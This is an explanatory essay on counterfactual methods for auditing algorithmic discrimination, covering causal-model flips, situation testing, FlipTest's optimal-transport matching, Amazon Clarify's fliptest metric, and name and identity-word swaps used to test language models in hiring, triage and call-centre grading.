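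More data would help with that problem, but data can't always show which equation is right. Suppose that men's incomes, in thousands, are 50 + U, where U is distributed symmetrically around zero. Women's incomes might be 42 + U or 42 − U. Both equations produce the same distribution of incomes among women, so we couldn't distinguish them with a survey, or even with an experiment that somehow assigned sex at random. But they give different answers for the woman on 45 thousand. Under the first equation, her U is 3, and she would have earned 53 as a man and got the loan. Under the second, her U is −3, and she would have earned 47 and still been rejected.

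The second equation implies that whatever raises a man's pay lowers a woman's. Most people would reject it for that reason, but they would be relying on their understanding of the labour market, not on the data. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that structural equations are "in general unfalsifiable" even with experimental data on every variable, and advise treating the untestable parts as provisional conjectures.

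Some conjectures are much more contentious than a pay gap. In a second illustration, Kusner and colleagues modelled 38,609 police stops of men in New York in 2014. They attributed what happened at each stop to the man's race and a single hidden factor called "criminality", which they assumed was independent of race. They did not claim a solid theoretical basis for this model. Someone who thought the factor partly reflected how heavily police patrolled a man's neighbourhood would write different equations and get different answers about who would have avoided arrest if he had been White.

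An auditor can at least show how much the result depends on the model by reporting the flip rate under several models. For the bank, the flip rate is 10 percent with an assumed pay gap of 3 thousand, 20 percent with 5 thousand and 40 percent with 8 thousand. All of these flips favour men, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size. An auditor can also avoid writing equations by comparing each applicant with a matched person from the other group, as Black and colleagues do in *FlipTest*.

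### Can anyone switch a person's race?

Some critics think the problem is more basic than the choice of equations. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, argues that it is a mistake to define racial discrimination as the effect of changing a person's race while everything else stays the same. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) finds the same causal notion in audit studies of hiring, fairness criteria for algorithms and American law.

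Kohler-Hausmann thinks statisticians missed the point when they objected that nobody can change a person's race, so it makes no sense to ask what the change would cause. Researchers can change the signs of race. In a 1984 television sketch, Eddie Murphy put on white makeup and went around New York to see how people treated a white man, and audit studies do something similar with names. But if Murphy had been white since birth, he would have had a different upbringing and education, and perhaps a different way of dressing, speaking and joking. If only his race were changed at 23, he would look white but would still have lived a Black man's life.

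Her argument depends on social constructivism, a view common among social scientists. On this view, racial categories come from slavery, colonisation, segregation and immigration law, not from biology. Skin colour and names are only the signs by which people recognise the categories. These signs also affect how people interpret everything else about a person, so someone judging two applicants who differ "only" in race may not see their credentials as the same.

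Hu and Kohler-Hausmann extend the argument to causal models, even though these models change other features along with race or sex. Causal models assume modularity, which means that an auditor can alter one link in the model without disturbing the others. Under this assumption, an auditor could remove the link between sex and choice of department at Berkeley, and "sex" would keep its meaning and its other effects. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reject this assumption by comparing being a woman to being Catholic. Believing in the resurrection and going to Mass on Sunday are part of what Catholicism is, not effects it produces in a person. If all Catholics went to synagogue on Saturdays instead, Catholicism would be a different religion. In the same way, they argue, the view of mathematics as a male subject is part of what being a man or a woman means in our society.

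They defend this view by asking what would follow if sex were only a bodily trait. Suppose an admissions officer rejects people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them. This is irrational and unkind, but it isn't the kind of wrong that discrimination law exists to prevent, because nothing else in life depends on earlobes. Sex is different because it affects pay, careers and how others see a person. A causal diagram separates these things from sex and lists them as its effects.

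The earlobe example is a direct objection to flip rates. If the bank had given its six points for unattached earlobes instead of for being a man, switching only the earlobe attribute could have produced the same 30 percent. The formula does not distinguish the two banks, so the auditor has to use knowledge about society to judge that one of them discriminates.

Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, argue that a counterfactual about race may have no definite answer. Their example is Nora, a Latina woman with an income of $40,000, whom a lender turned down but would have approved at $60,000. If she were not Latina but still earned $40,000, she would not have got the loan. If she instead had the income that her talents would have earned someone outside that group, she might have. Philosophers usually evaluate such statements by considering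 the possible world most similar to ours in which she is not Latina, but Kasirzadeh and Smart argue that similarity is too vague to choose between these two worlds. They propose ten kinds of question to settle before using counterfactuals, including what the auditor takes race to be, whom the auditor consulted about it, and what is lost by turning it into a variable.

However, their description of counterfactual fairness is not quite right. They write that it requires everything else about the person to stay the same, but that describes the attribute-only switch. In the law school model, a student's grades and test score change along with race, and in the bank example the woman's income changes too. So the complaint that other features should change is a reason to prefer the causal switch over the attribute-only one. The complaint about modularity applies to both.

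### Two replies

One reply is to change how the decision-maker perceives the applicant instead of changing the applicant. Kohler-Hausmann attributes the clearest version of this reply to the statisticians James Greiner and Donald Rubin. In it, the researcher controls whether the applicant appears to be Black or White when an employer reads the application. The applicant's past has already happened by then, so the researcher can hold it fixed without imagining a different life. Kusner and colleagues similarly interpret experiments with names on job applications as interventions on "race perception".

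This requires some strong assumptions about people. Every employer must have the same clear-cut idea of what "Black" and "White" mean, and it must make no difference whether a name, a photograph or an accent conveys race. The first assumption is easier to satisfy with software, because an auditor testing one classifier doesn't have to worry about differences between employers and knows exactly what input the classifier received. The second remains a problem wherever the classifier picks up race from several signals. Kohler-Hausmann's basic objection also still stands, since the effect studied in the reply is the effect of a sign, even though it is called the effect of race.

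The reply also narrows the question, because once the bank has dropped its six points, there is no signal of sex left to change, and the bank passes the test whatever women earn. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) report that most researchers in causal inference now define the effect of race this way and commonly equate it with disparate treatment.

Kohler-Hausmann still accepts that audit studies can provide evidence of discrimination. On her account, they do so because people share a moral conviction that applicants with the same credentials deserve the same treatment, not because the studies isolate race. It seems reasonable to read a flip rate the same way. The rate measures how often the classifier's decisions change, but calling those changes unfair requires a view about which features should entitle someone to a loan. An auditor who holds those features fixed has already taken such a view.

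The other reply is to model the links explicitly. Alvarez and Ruggieri (2023), in *Counterfactual Situation Testing*, distinguish changing the attribute with all else equal from changing it along with whatever must change as a result, and they take Kohler-Hausmann's critique as a reason to do the latter. In their example, a bank rejects a woman with a salary of 35,000 and a balance of 7,048. The usual legal comparison would be with men who have similar finances. Their causal model gives her a salary of 50,796 and a balance of 13,852 as a man, so they compare the bank's treatment of people like her with its treatment of men who have about that much. In their experiments, this method found more cases of possible discrimination than the usual comparison did. This is some evidence that the choice of comparison matters, but the higher count is not necessarily more accurate.

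Alvarez and Ruggieri (2025) think critics of counterfactuals have overlooked that a properly specified model can also change the other features. Changing them answers the objection that the auditor ignores how race and sex shape a person's life. It doesn't answer Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's objection, because the equations still treat being a woman as separate from earning less. Kusner and colleagues defend that separation on practical grounds. They regard a variable such as race as shorthand for many specific events, each of which someone could in principle change, though not all of them together, and they think it counterproductive to deny that race can be a cause.

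The remaining difficulty is deciding whether the model is "specified properly". Alvarez and Ruggieri say the model has no ground truth and records "an agreed view" of the problem, which need not be the only or the correct one. They want domain experts and the people affected to help write it before anyone runs the test, but they don't work out how a bank, a regulator and rejected applicants would agree.

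## Can people from the other group stand in for the counterfactual?

An auditor who distrusts the equations can instead look for a real man who resembles the rejected woman and see what the bank decided about him. His file can't describe an impossible person, and nobody has to estimate how much being a woman lowers someone's pay. The auditor also doesn't need access to the classifier, only a list of past applicants and the bank's decisions about them. But no man resembles her in every way, so someone has to decide which differences matter.

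### Situation testing

Situation testing is a legal method that compares pairs of similar people who differ only in a protected attribute, much as the American audit studies of hiring did. Luong, Ruggieri and Turini (2011), in *k-NN as an implementation of situation testing for discrimination discovery and prevention*, turned it into a search through records of past decisions. For a rejected woman, the search works like this:

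1. Choose a number of neighbours, k, such as 15 or 30.
2. Find the k women in the records who are most like her, and the k men who are most like her.
3. Subtract the share of those men whom the bank rejected from the share of those women whom it rejected.
4. Flag her case if the difference is above zero by more than chance would explain.

The fourth step needs a margin of error. Alvarez and Ruggieri calculate the lowest plausible difference as (p₁ − p₂) − 1.645 × √((p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))/k), where p₁ is the women's rejection rate and p₂ the men's. If the bank rejected 8 of 16 similar women and none of 16 similar men, the difference is 0.50 and the lowest plausible difference is 0.29, so they count the case as statistically significant.

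The search has to look in each group separately. *A survey on measuring indirect discrimination in machine learning* (2015) describes a related measure, consistency, which compares each person with their nearest neighbours from any group. Suppose a lender rejects every Black resident of a town and accepts every White one, and the two groups live in different districts. Each person's nearest neighbours then received the same decision, so the lender gets a perfect consistency score.

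Luong, Ruggieri and Turini also trained a classifier to recognise the flagged cases. This classifier describes the circumstances in which discrimination tends to occur. They changed the recorded decisions in the flagged cases before training a new decision-making classifier, so that it would not learn from the original decisions.

### Centring the men's group on a causal counterfactual

If being a woman lowered the rejected woman's salary, she probably had to do more than a man to earn the same amount. In counterfactual situation testing, Alvarez and Ruggieri therefore still select women who resemble her, but they select men who resemble her causal counterfactual. In their loan example, they search for men with a salary near 50,796 and a balance near 13,852, instead of her actual 35,000 and 7,048.

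Those figures come from 5,000 simulated loan applicants. In the simulation, being a woman lowers a person's salary by 15,000 on average. It also lowers her balance, by about 1,200 directly and by 30 percent of whatever she loses in salary. The bank's classifier does not take sex as an input, and approves anyone whose salary plus five times their balance exceeds 225,000. The applicant in the example illustrates the search well, but she scores 70,240 as a woman and 120,056 as a man, so the bank would reject her either way.

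The simulated bank approves about 39 percent of women and 61 percent of men. (Alvarez and Ruggieri give 13.5 and 40 percent, but these add up to the overall approval rate, so they must be shares of all applicants.) Alvarez and Ruggieri also tested an invented admissions rule on the law school data that Kusner and colleagues had used. The table shows how many people each method flagged, out of 1,712 women in the loan data and about 3,500 non-White applicants in the law school data.

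| Method | Loans, k = 15 | Loans, k = 250 | Law school, race, k = 15 | Law school, race, k = 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Situation testing | 55 | 204 | 33 | 78 |
| Counterfactual situation testing | 288 | 534 | 256 | 503 |
| Person's own causal flip | 376 | 376 | 231 | 231 |
| Counterfactual situation testing, with the person and their counterfactual added to the groups | 420 | 557 | 286 | 503 |

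Ordinary situation testing flagged 55 women even though the classifier ignores sex and must treat a man and a woman with identical finances identically. This happened because the matched men and women did not have identical finances. In those 55 cases, the similar women averaged 224,837 on the bank's scale and the similar men 227,919, and these averages fall on opposite sides of the threshold. For a classifier that ignores the protected attribute, situation testing therefore gives the same result as switching only that attribute, plus some matching error, and closer matches would bring the count towards zero. Situation testing is more informative when the auditor has records of decisions but can't rerun the process that made them.

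Adding the causal counterfactual gives far higher counts because it includes the effect of sex on salaries and balances, which is built into the simulation. In the law school data, the two methods differ much less for sex than for race. At k = 15, situation testing flagged 77 women and the causal version 78, which fits the earlier finding that sex had little effect on grades or test scores in the fitted model.

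Alvarez and Ruggieri also report that their method finds discrimination even when the classifier is counterfactually fair, but the bank's classifier is not, since its decisions flip for 376 women. At k = 15, they found 44 more women whose own decisions do not flip but whose neighbours fared worse than the neighbours of their male counterparts. The difference was statistically significant for 31 of the 44.

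They explain these as borderline cases. The woman and her counterfactual are both close to the threshold and on the same side of it, but some of her neighbours are on the other side. In all 44 cases, the men's group contains no rejections and includes the woman's counterfactual, so she and her counterfactual must both be on the approving side. On average, about 5 of the 16 women in her group were rejected. A regulator looking for a pattern might want to know about that, but the 44 women themselves have little to complain about, since they got their loans.

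The result also depends heavily on the number of neighbours, k. As k grows, each group includes people less and less like the woman in question, until the comparison is between all women and all men. In the loan data, that comparison would flag every woman, including the richest, because the bank rejects women more often overall. Alvarez and Ruggieri expect courts or technical requirements to set k, and note that 30 is common in manual situation testing.

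Their method can also test two protected attributes at once. At k = 15, it flagged only 8 of about 1,800 non-White women when it tested race and sex separately and required both tests to show a difference. When it treated "non-White woman" as a single status, it flagged 130. Alvarez and Ruggieri take this as support for legal scholars who want the law to recognise discrimination against people at the intersection of two groups. But race accounts for most of the difference. Among the women flagged only by the joint test, the two groups being compared had average rejection rates of 93 and 23 percent in the race test, and 96 and 94 percent in the sex test. A woman disadvantaged almost entirely through her race won't be flagged if the method also requires a disadvantage through her sex.

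### Pairing everyone at once

A nearest-neighbour search can use the same man many times and leave other men out. Suppose another branch of the bank has four female and four male applicants and approves anyone who earns at least 50 thousand.

| Woman's income and decision | Nearest man | Man under one-to-one pairing |
|---|---|---|
| 40, reject | 46, reject | 46, reject |
| 45, reject | 46, reject | 53, **approve** |
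| 48, reject | 46, reject | 58, **approve** |
| 60, approve | 58, approve | 70, approve |

The man on 46 is the nearest match for three of the women, and no woman is matched with the man on 53 or the man on 70. No decisions flip, although the branch approves three of the four men and one of the four women. If each man can be matched only once, two decisions flip.

FlipTest, the method of Black and colleagues, uses one-to-one pairings of this kind. Of all the ways to pair the women with the men, it looks for the one with the smallest total distance, which mathematicians call an optimal transport map. If S is the set of women, S′ the set of men and c(x, x′) the cost of pairing x with x′, the map f is the one-to-one pairing that minimises

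(1/n) × Σ c(xᵢ, f(xᵢ))

Black and colleagues compute the cost by adding up the absolute differences between two people over all their features and squaring the sum. They chose this cost because it gave reliable results, but the method also works with others.

Squaring the moves can change who flips. In the branch example, the pairing in the table moves the women by 6, 8, 10 and 10 thousand, a total of 34. Pairing the woman on 40 with the man on 53 and the woman on 45 with the man on 46 instead gives moves of 13, 1, 10 and 10, which also total 34. Without squaring, the two pairings are equally good, but the second flips the woman on 40 instead of the woman on 45. The squares add up to 300 for the first pairing and 370 for the second, so squaring selects the first.

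With a single feature such as income, this cost function pairs people by rank, so the best-paid woman is matched with the best-paid man. Black and colleagues present the lack of causal assumptions as an advantage of their method, but pairing by rank gives the same answers as a particular causal model. Recall the two equations for women's incomes, 42 + U and 42 − U, which no one could tell apart from data. Transport matches the woman on 45 thousand with a man on 53, as the first equation does, because moving everyone up by 8 thousand turns the women's incomes into the men's at the lowest total cost. An auditor who uses transport in effect accepts the first equation, the more plausible one, without writing it down.

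#### The neural-network approximation

Computers can find the exact pairing, but the calculation is slow for large datasets and gives no match for anyone outside the data. The pairing is also unstable. When Black and colleagues drew new samples of 500 people, the same person's match changed drastically.

They therefore train a generative adversarial network, a pair of neural networks that learn by competing. The generator, G, takes a woman's features and outputs a man's. The critic, D, learns to give high scores to the generator's men and low scores to real ones. The generator tries to minimise

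(1/n) × Σ D(G(x)) + (λ/n) × Σ c(x, G(x))

The first term is small when the critic scores the generated men as real. The second is small when each man is close to the woman he was generated from, and λ sets its weight. Black and colleagues prove that if the generated men match the real ones exactly, the best generator is an exact optimal transport map. The first term is then the critic's average score for the real men, which is the same for every such generator, so only the distance is left to minimise.

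In practice, the generated men never match the real ones exactly. A woman's match is also now an invented man instead of one from the data, although he resembles the men the classifier was trained on.

#### Flipsets

The flipset contains everyone whose decision differs from their match's. Black and colleagues divide it into the positive flipset, the women the classifier approves but whose matches it rejects, and the negative flipset, the women it rejects but whose matches it approves. In the branch example, the women earning 45 and 48 thousand form the negative flipset, and the positive flipset is empty.

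The two flipsets are the same size exactly when the classifier satisfies demographic parity, provided that the groups are equally large and the map is exact. To see why, call a pair "double" if the classifier approves both people in it. Every approved woman is either in the positive flipset or in a double pair. Every approved man is either the match of a woman in the negative flipset or in a double pair. Therefore

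approved women − approved men = positive flipset − negative flipset

For the branch, this gives 1 − 3 = 0 − 2. A similar result for Themis required sex to be independent of everything else, but here the one-to-one pairing is enough. Black and colleagues extend the proof to comparisons among people with the same true outcome, such as borrowers who repaid.

The difference in size between the flipsets therefore gives an auditor no information beyond the approval rates. Even a bank that looks only at income will produce flips if more men than women earn above the threshold. FlipTest also shows how many people flip in each direction and who they are. If both flipsets are large, a classifier with equal approval rates may still be treating some women worse than their matches and others better.

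To suggest why, Black and colleagues produce a transparency report. For each feature, they calculate the average difference between the people in a flipset and their matches, and the average sign of that difference (+1 or −1), which shows whether it nearly always goes the same way. They rank the features on each measure and treat those at the top as candidates for closer investigation.

### What FlipTest found

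Black and colleagues first tried the method on a classifier they had biased on purpose. They built it from Chicago police records compiled to predict who would be involved in a shooting, using only age and narcotics arrests. Narcotics arrests are correlated with race in these records, and are arguably a worse guide to violence than arrests for violent offences. The classifier marked 3,683 Black people as high risk, and 1,290 of them (35 percent) had White matches marked as low risk. Of the 37,877 Black people marked as low risk, only 4 had high-risk matches. Narcotics arrests ranked first in the transparency report, so the method identified the planted bias.

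Matching with a transport map worked less well when the comparison included only people whom the original police scores had put at high risk. The Black people in this group varied much more in age than the White people, who were nearly all young. Because a transport map has to reproduce the whole White distribution, it matched some older Black people with young White people. The classifier relies mostly on age and marked only the young as high risk.

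Black and colleagues also trained maps in the opposite direction, since exact maps would give the same pairs both ways. For this high-risk group, the Black-to-White map found 216 pairs in which only the Black person was marked as high risk and 102 in which only the White person was. The White-to-Black map found 0 of the first kind and 190 of the second, which would suggest a bias against White people. Black and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the small number of White people in this group, under 700.

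The hiring experiment uses data that Zachary Lipton and colleagues invented to criticise a common way of making classifiers fair. The data contain only work experience and hair length, and men have more experience and shorter hair on average. A training method that pushes men's and women's hiring rates together rewards long hair, because people with long hair are usually women. Lipton and colleagues pointed out that this helps long-haired men and harms short-haired women, though hair has nothing to do with the job.

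Black and colleagues trained such a model and tested it on 10,000 men and 10,000 women. The hiring rates looked close to fair, at 27 percent for men and 30 percent for women, but the model rejected 715 women whose male matches it hired, and hired 1,215 women whose male matches it rejected. Together, these two flipsets contained nearly one woman in five.

The 715 disadvantaged women had shorter hair and more experience than the average woman. Compared with their matches, though, they had much less experience (by 1.3 standard deviations) and slightly longer hair. The 1,215 advantaged women had much longer hair than their matches (by 1.6 standard deviations) and slightly less experience. An employer could defend many of the 715 rejections on the basis of experience, but could hardly defend the 1,215 cases in which hair length decided the outcome. Black and colleagues conclude that the model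 discriminates against some men.

These counts also show how approximate the map is. By the proof above, if the map were exact, the two flipsets would differ in size by the difference in the number of people hired from each group. The hiring rates differ by about 3 percentage points, or 300 people, and by 400 at most after allowing for rounding, but the flipsets differ by 500. The map from men to women came closer, with 774 and 1,075 pairs in the corresponding flipsets, a difference of 301. Both maps show many flips in each direction, but either count could be off by a hundred or more.

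The third experiment reuses the law school data, with a classifier that predicts whether a student will finish in the top half of the class and takes race as one of its inputs. Black and colleagues compared transport with counterfactuals from the causal model of Kusner and colleagues. When they switched Black students to White, 811 predictions flipped with the causal model and 835 with transport, all to the top half. They conclude that transport can give nearly identical results without a causal model.

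That agreement is easier to reach than it sounds, because the classifier predicted that no Black student would finish in the top half, so each method only has to determine whether a student's White counterpart would. The map in the other direction also raises a doubt, because with a classifier like this, exact maps would flip the same share of students in both directions. The map from White to Black students flipped 8,943, or 61 percent if Black and colleagues applied it to all 14,649 White students they trained it on. The map from Black to White students flipped 835 of 1,008, or 83 percent. Transport and the causal model agree with each other better than the two transport maps do.

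### Amazon's version

Amazon offered a simpler test of this kind to customers of its cloud service. *Amazon SageMaker Clarify* (2021) describes a tool for finding bias in classifiers, and one of its metrics is a "Counterfactual Fliptest". It uses nearest neighbours instead of transport. As AWS's *Counterfactual Fliptest (FT)* explains, the metric is

FT = (F⁺ − F⁻)/n

where n is the number of people in the disfavoured group. F⁺ is the number of them who got an unfavourable decision while their nearest neighbours in the favoured group got a favourable one, and F⁻ is the number for whom it was the other way round. (The plus sign has the opposite meaning in FlipTest's hiring example, where the positive flipset contains the women who did better than their matches.)

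The metric is a net rate, so flips in opposite directions cancel. Suppose a bank has 1,000 female applicants. It rejects 200 whose nearest male neighbours it approves, and approves 200 whose nearest male neighbours it rejects. FT is then (200 − 200)/1,000 = 0, although the decisions for 40 percent of the women differ from those for their neighbours. The counts from the hiring model, 715 and 1,215 out of 10,000, would give an FT of −0.05. AWS explains that values near zero mean the two kinds of flip balance out, but someone who sees only the figure can't tell whether flips cancelled or none occurred.

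A later variant, in *ComplAI* (De, Panchanan and colleagues, 2022), loses still more information by taking the absolute value of the difference, which removes its direction. It converts the result into a fairness score of 100 × (1 − FT) percent, so the bank with 400 flips would score 100.

De and colleagues also think nearest neighbours are inaccurate when the dataset is small, so they add invented people to provide closer matches. They generate each one by changing a real person's features until the classifier changes its decision. The invented people therefore tend to lie near the threshold, which could itself produce extra flips.

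Amazon closed the tool to new customers on July 30, 2026, but existing customers can still use it. AWS's *Clarify availability change* advises others to calculate the bias metrics themselves, saying they are standard formulas based on counts of correct and incorrect predictions in each group. That is true of approval rates, but not of the flip test, which needs everyone's features and a way to measure distance. Anyone replacing the tool will have to make the choices that were built into it.

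### Who counts as similar

All these methods depend on a measure of distance between people, and *From Laws to Algorithms Detecting Unfairness in Machine Learning Models* (2024) lists the need to define one as a drawback of individual tests in general. Alvarez and Ruggieri use a common formula that averages the distances on each feature. For a number such as income, the distance is the difference between two people divided by the range of that feature in the data. For a category such as occupation, it is 0 if the two match and 1 if they don't. A different occupation therefore counts as much as the gap between the lowest and highest incomes in the data.

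An unrelated applicant can change the test's result. Suppose the bank rejects a woman who earns 48 thousand and has 10 thousand in savings. It approves a man who earns 52 thousand and has the same savings, and rejects another man who earns 48 thousand and has 7 thousand in savings. If incomes in the data span 100 thousand and savings span 40 thousand, her distance is 0.020 to the first man and 0.038 to the second. The approved man is nearer, so her decision flips. If someone with 400 thousand in savings then applies, the range of savings becomes ten times as wide. Her distance to the second man falls to 0.004 and her decision no longer flips, even though she, the two men and the bank's rule are unchanged.

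Researchers can try to learn the distance from data instead. *From Laws to Algorithms Detecting Unfairness in Machine Learning Models* describes an algorithm by Lenders and Calders that learns how much weight to give each feature. This removes some arbitrary choices, but the data may contain the discrimination that the auditor is looking for. If past lenders used postcode as a stand-in for race, the learned distance might weight postcode heavily. The auditor would then compare Black applicants mainly with White applicants from the same postcodes, and could miss the discrimination.

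Another choice is whether to compare people with the same features or people with the same rank within their own group. Black and colleagues illustrate it with a classifier that judges people only by their number of previous arrests, where one group of 10,000 has more arrests than the other. FairTest, an older tool that compares people with similar numbers of arrests, found a gap between the groups overall but smaller gaps within every subgroup it examined. FlipTest compares people of similar rank, so it would typically match someone with one arrest in the first group with someone who has none in the second. It found 2,572 flips, all against the group with more arrests. Black and colleagues say that the choice should depend on the feature. Comparing people with similar numbers of arrests makes sense if arrests are a good guide to the risk of reoffending, but not if they are unrelated to it.

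Choosing a distance measure between people means deciding which features should entitle someone to a favourable decision. An auditor has to decide the same thing when choosing which causal paths are unfair. A causal diagram shows the answer, but it is easy to overlook in a distance measure. Black and colleagues concede that there is no easy way to decide which people are similar, and say they are not offering a conclusive definition of discrimination.

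A flip between matched people also doesn't show that the protected attribute caused the difference. Suppose the branch with four men and four women is next to a hospital, and three of the men are doctors who work there. Transport would still match the woman who earns 48 thousand with a man who earns 58 thousand and put her in the negative flipset. But his income may be higher because the hospital is nearby, in which case it isn't evidence of what she would have earned as a man. Black and colleagues accept this limit. They describe flipsets and transparency reports as a starting point, and recommend following them up with more demanding methods that measure how much each feature influences the classifier's decisions.

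## How is group membership switched in text?

The methods so far need data with a separate entry for each feature. A CV, a nurse's note or a call transcript has no entry for sex. Readers infer it from a first name, a pronoun, a women's hockey team among the hobbies or a phrase such as "59-year-old female". To test a language model on such documents, an auditor has to choose which words to change. If the decision then changes, it depends on those words, which may convey much besides the person's group.

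### Identity words and word lists

An early use of the test was on classifiers that detect abusive online comments. One of them, Perspective API, estimates the probability that a reader would find a comment toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful enough to drive people out of a discussion. A classifier may learn to treat the word "gay" as abuse if most comments containing it in the training data are insults. It may then score "I am gay" as more toxic than "I am straight".

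*Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (2018) makes an attribute-only switch in a sentence by replacing one identity word with another, such as "gay" with "straight" or "Asian" with "American", and then compares the classifier's outputs. The paper acknowledges that some swaps should change the output. If a commenter uses "gay" as an insult, replacing it with "straight" removes the insult, so a classifier that scores both versions the same is wrong about one of them. An auditor who swaps words automatically will count some of these correct changes as flips.

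Automatic swaps also need a list of identity words, and short lists cause errors. Klu and Sethi (2023), in *TIDE*, give the example of "black", which may be a race or a colour. Two terms can also refer to the same people with different attitudes, as "undocumented workers" and "illegal aliens" do, so swapping one for the other changes the tone but not the group. Klu and Sethi compiled 15,123 identity terms, compared with 50 in an earlier list, and noted which are pejorative and which have other meanings. They also tried to filter out the other meanings by checking whether a word describes a person. The filters did worse overall than matching every word on the list, because they discarded too many real mentions of identity.

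Instead of swapping the identity word, an auditor can delete it or have a language model rewrite the sentence. *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing* (2022) compares these methods on comments sent to Perspective API. A new version counted as good only if it was fluent, no longer referred to the group, deserved the same label as the original and stayed close to it in meaning. Deletion often left broken sentences. When it worked, substitution also worked 98.5 percent of the time, so these were mostly easy sentences. An auditor who deletes words and discards the failures is therefore probably testing the classifier on the easiest sentences. The language model produced a good version for only 75 percent of those easy sentences.

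### What a name conveys

Hiring audits usually switch the name at the top of the CV, as Bertrand and Mullainathan did with paper applications. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, point to evidence that a name also signals education, income and citizenship. Unlike people, language models split text into short pieces. A rare name usually takes more pieces than a common one, and the number of pieces can itself change the output. So if a classifier's decision changes when Emily Walsh is replaced with Lakisha Washington, the auditor can't tell how much of the change is due to race.

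Using many names for each group should average out the oddities of any one name. Keita and colleagues used between 670 and 1,452 different full names for each combination of sex and ethnic group, and put none on more than 12 CVs. But averaging doesn't remove an association that most of a group's names share, such as lower income.

A careless switch can change two attributes at once. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar, 2026) illustrates its test for sex bias by replacing "Michael" with "Priya". If the decision flips, the cause could be the agent's sex or apparent Indian background.

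The model may also miss the signal. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) describes a check in which eight models had to state the race and sex of each invented applicant. They recognised the intended group about as well as people recognise race from the names on CVs. Keita and colleagues used pronouns and a line about memberships and languages in addition to names. Four models identified the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions in at least 98.5 percent of answers, but the Native American versions in only 48 percent and the White versions in 8 percent, mostly because they answered that they couldn't tell. Comparing Black and White applicants in this study is therefore closer to comparing Black applicants with applicants of unstated race.

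### Stating the attribute outright

An auditor who writes "female" into the file tests how the model responds to the attribute itself, without relying on the model to guess it from a name. Young and Matthews (2026), in *EQUITRIAGE*, tested both signals on emergency triage, where a nurse gives each arriving patient a level from 1 (most urgent) to 5. They took real records from a Boston hospital, which contain no names, and added first names typical of each patient's sex and race. The switched version had the opposite sex, matching pronouns and a new first name typical of the same race, while the complaint, vital signs and medications stayed the same. They excluded conditions such as pregnancy, which left 9,346 pairs, and ran the pairs through five language models. They counted any change of level within a pair as a flip.

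| Model | Flip rate | Flips that made the female version less urgent, per flip that made the male version less urgent | Flip rate with name, age and sex removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 0.92 | 63.5% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 0.92 | 13.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 2.15 | 11.9% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 1.34 | 0.5% |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 1.11 | 4.8% |

Young and Matthews decided in advance to attribute a flip rate of up to 5 percent to random variation, and they concluded that all five models were sensitive to sex. The last column makes this conclusion doubtful for Nemotron, Mistral and DeepSeek. The two files in a pair should be identical once the name, age and sex are removed, so the remaining flips come from the model giving different answers to the same question. These three models flipped about as often in that test as in the original one, or more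 often.

The direction of the flips is better evidence. Random variation should lead a model to rate the female version less urgent about as often as the male version. DeepSeek rated the female version less urgent more than twice as often, and the ratio fell to 1.00 when Young and Matthews removed the name, age and sex. Its flip rate was 12.0 percent, with about 8.2 points against the female version and 3.8 against the male version, a net rate of 4.4 points. Nemotron flipped more than three times as often, but its net rate was only about 1.8 points, against the male version. The disparity in DeepSeek's flips was largest for chest pain, where 91 flips went against the woman and 10 against the man. Medical knowledge could explain some of this disparity, since heart disease tends to develop earlier in men. But hospitals are known to underrate the urgency of heart attacks in women, so the model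 could just as well have learned a mistake from medical writing.

To separate the effect of the name from that of the label, Young and Matthews changed one at a time. With DeepSeek, changing only the stated sex and pronouns gave a ratio of 1.57. Changing only the name, to another of the same sex and race (such as Keisha to Aaliyah), gave 1.02. The label therefore accounted for much of the effect, and a matching name strengthened it.

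Gemini's answer flipped 19.2 percent of the time when only the stated sex changed, 18.5 percent when Keisha became Aaliyah, and 18.0 percent when the name and sex were removed but the age remained. Most of these flips probably came from a change of online service. Young and Matthews ran the altered files through a different service from the one that had processed the originals, and the flip rate was nearly the same whatever they changed in the files.

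Legal documents state many attributes outright. In *LLMs on Trial*, Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) took 1,100 Chinese criminal cases and replaced the text stating an attribute, such as the defendant's sex, with alternatives. They left out cases in which the law makes the attribute relevant, such as the defendant's occupation in a bribery trial. They measured inconsistency, which is how often a model's sentence changed at all, separately from bias, which is whether sentences became systematically longer for one group. Across 16 models, those with more inconsistency tended to show less bias. Nemotron and DeepSeek differ in the same way in the triage test, which is another reason to report the direction of flips along with the rate.

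### Adding cues and rewriting the text

A name in a transcript is easy to overlook, so auditors sometimes strengthen the signal by adding to the text. Mayilvaghanan and colleagues tested software that grades call-centre staff by answering questions about their calls, such as whether the agent greeted the customer. They used 3,000 real transcripts and 18 language models, and counted a flip when a yes became a no or the reverse. They changed the transcripts in three ways:

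- editing what was there, such as the agent's name and pronouns
- inserting new material, such as a few Spanish words for a Hispanic agent, "Inshallah" for a Muslim one or a mention of a screen reader
- putting a header above the transcript with facts about the agent, such as past scores

Mayilvaghanan and colleagues used another language model, Claude 4 Sonnet, to check whether each new transcript kept the original's meaning. They discarded the ones that failed and tried again up to three times.

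The 18 models had average flip rates from 5.4 to 13.0 percent, but these cover all 13 features in the study, including politeness and past scores. Changing the agent's sex flipped 6.8 percent of answers on average. Changing the agent's ethnicity flipped 6.0 percent when only the name changed and 9.7 percent when the new name came with cues in the agent's speech. The models may discriminate more when the agent's ethnicity is clearer, or they may be responding to the way the agent now speaks. A few words in a language the customer may not know could be relevant to whether the agent communicated clearly, even if the meaning of the conversation stays the same.

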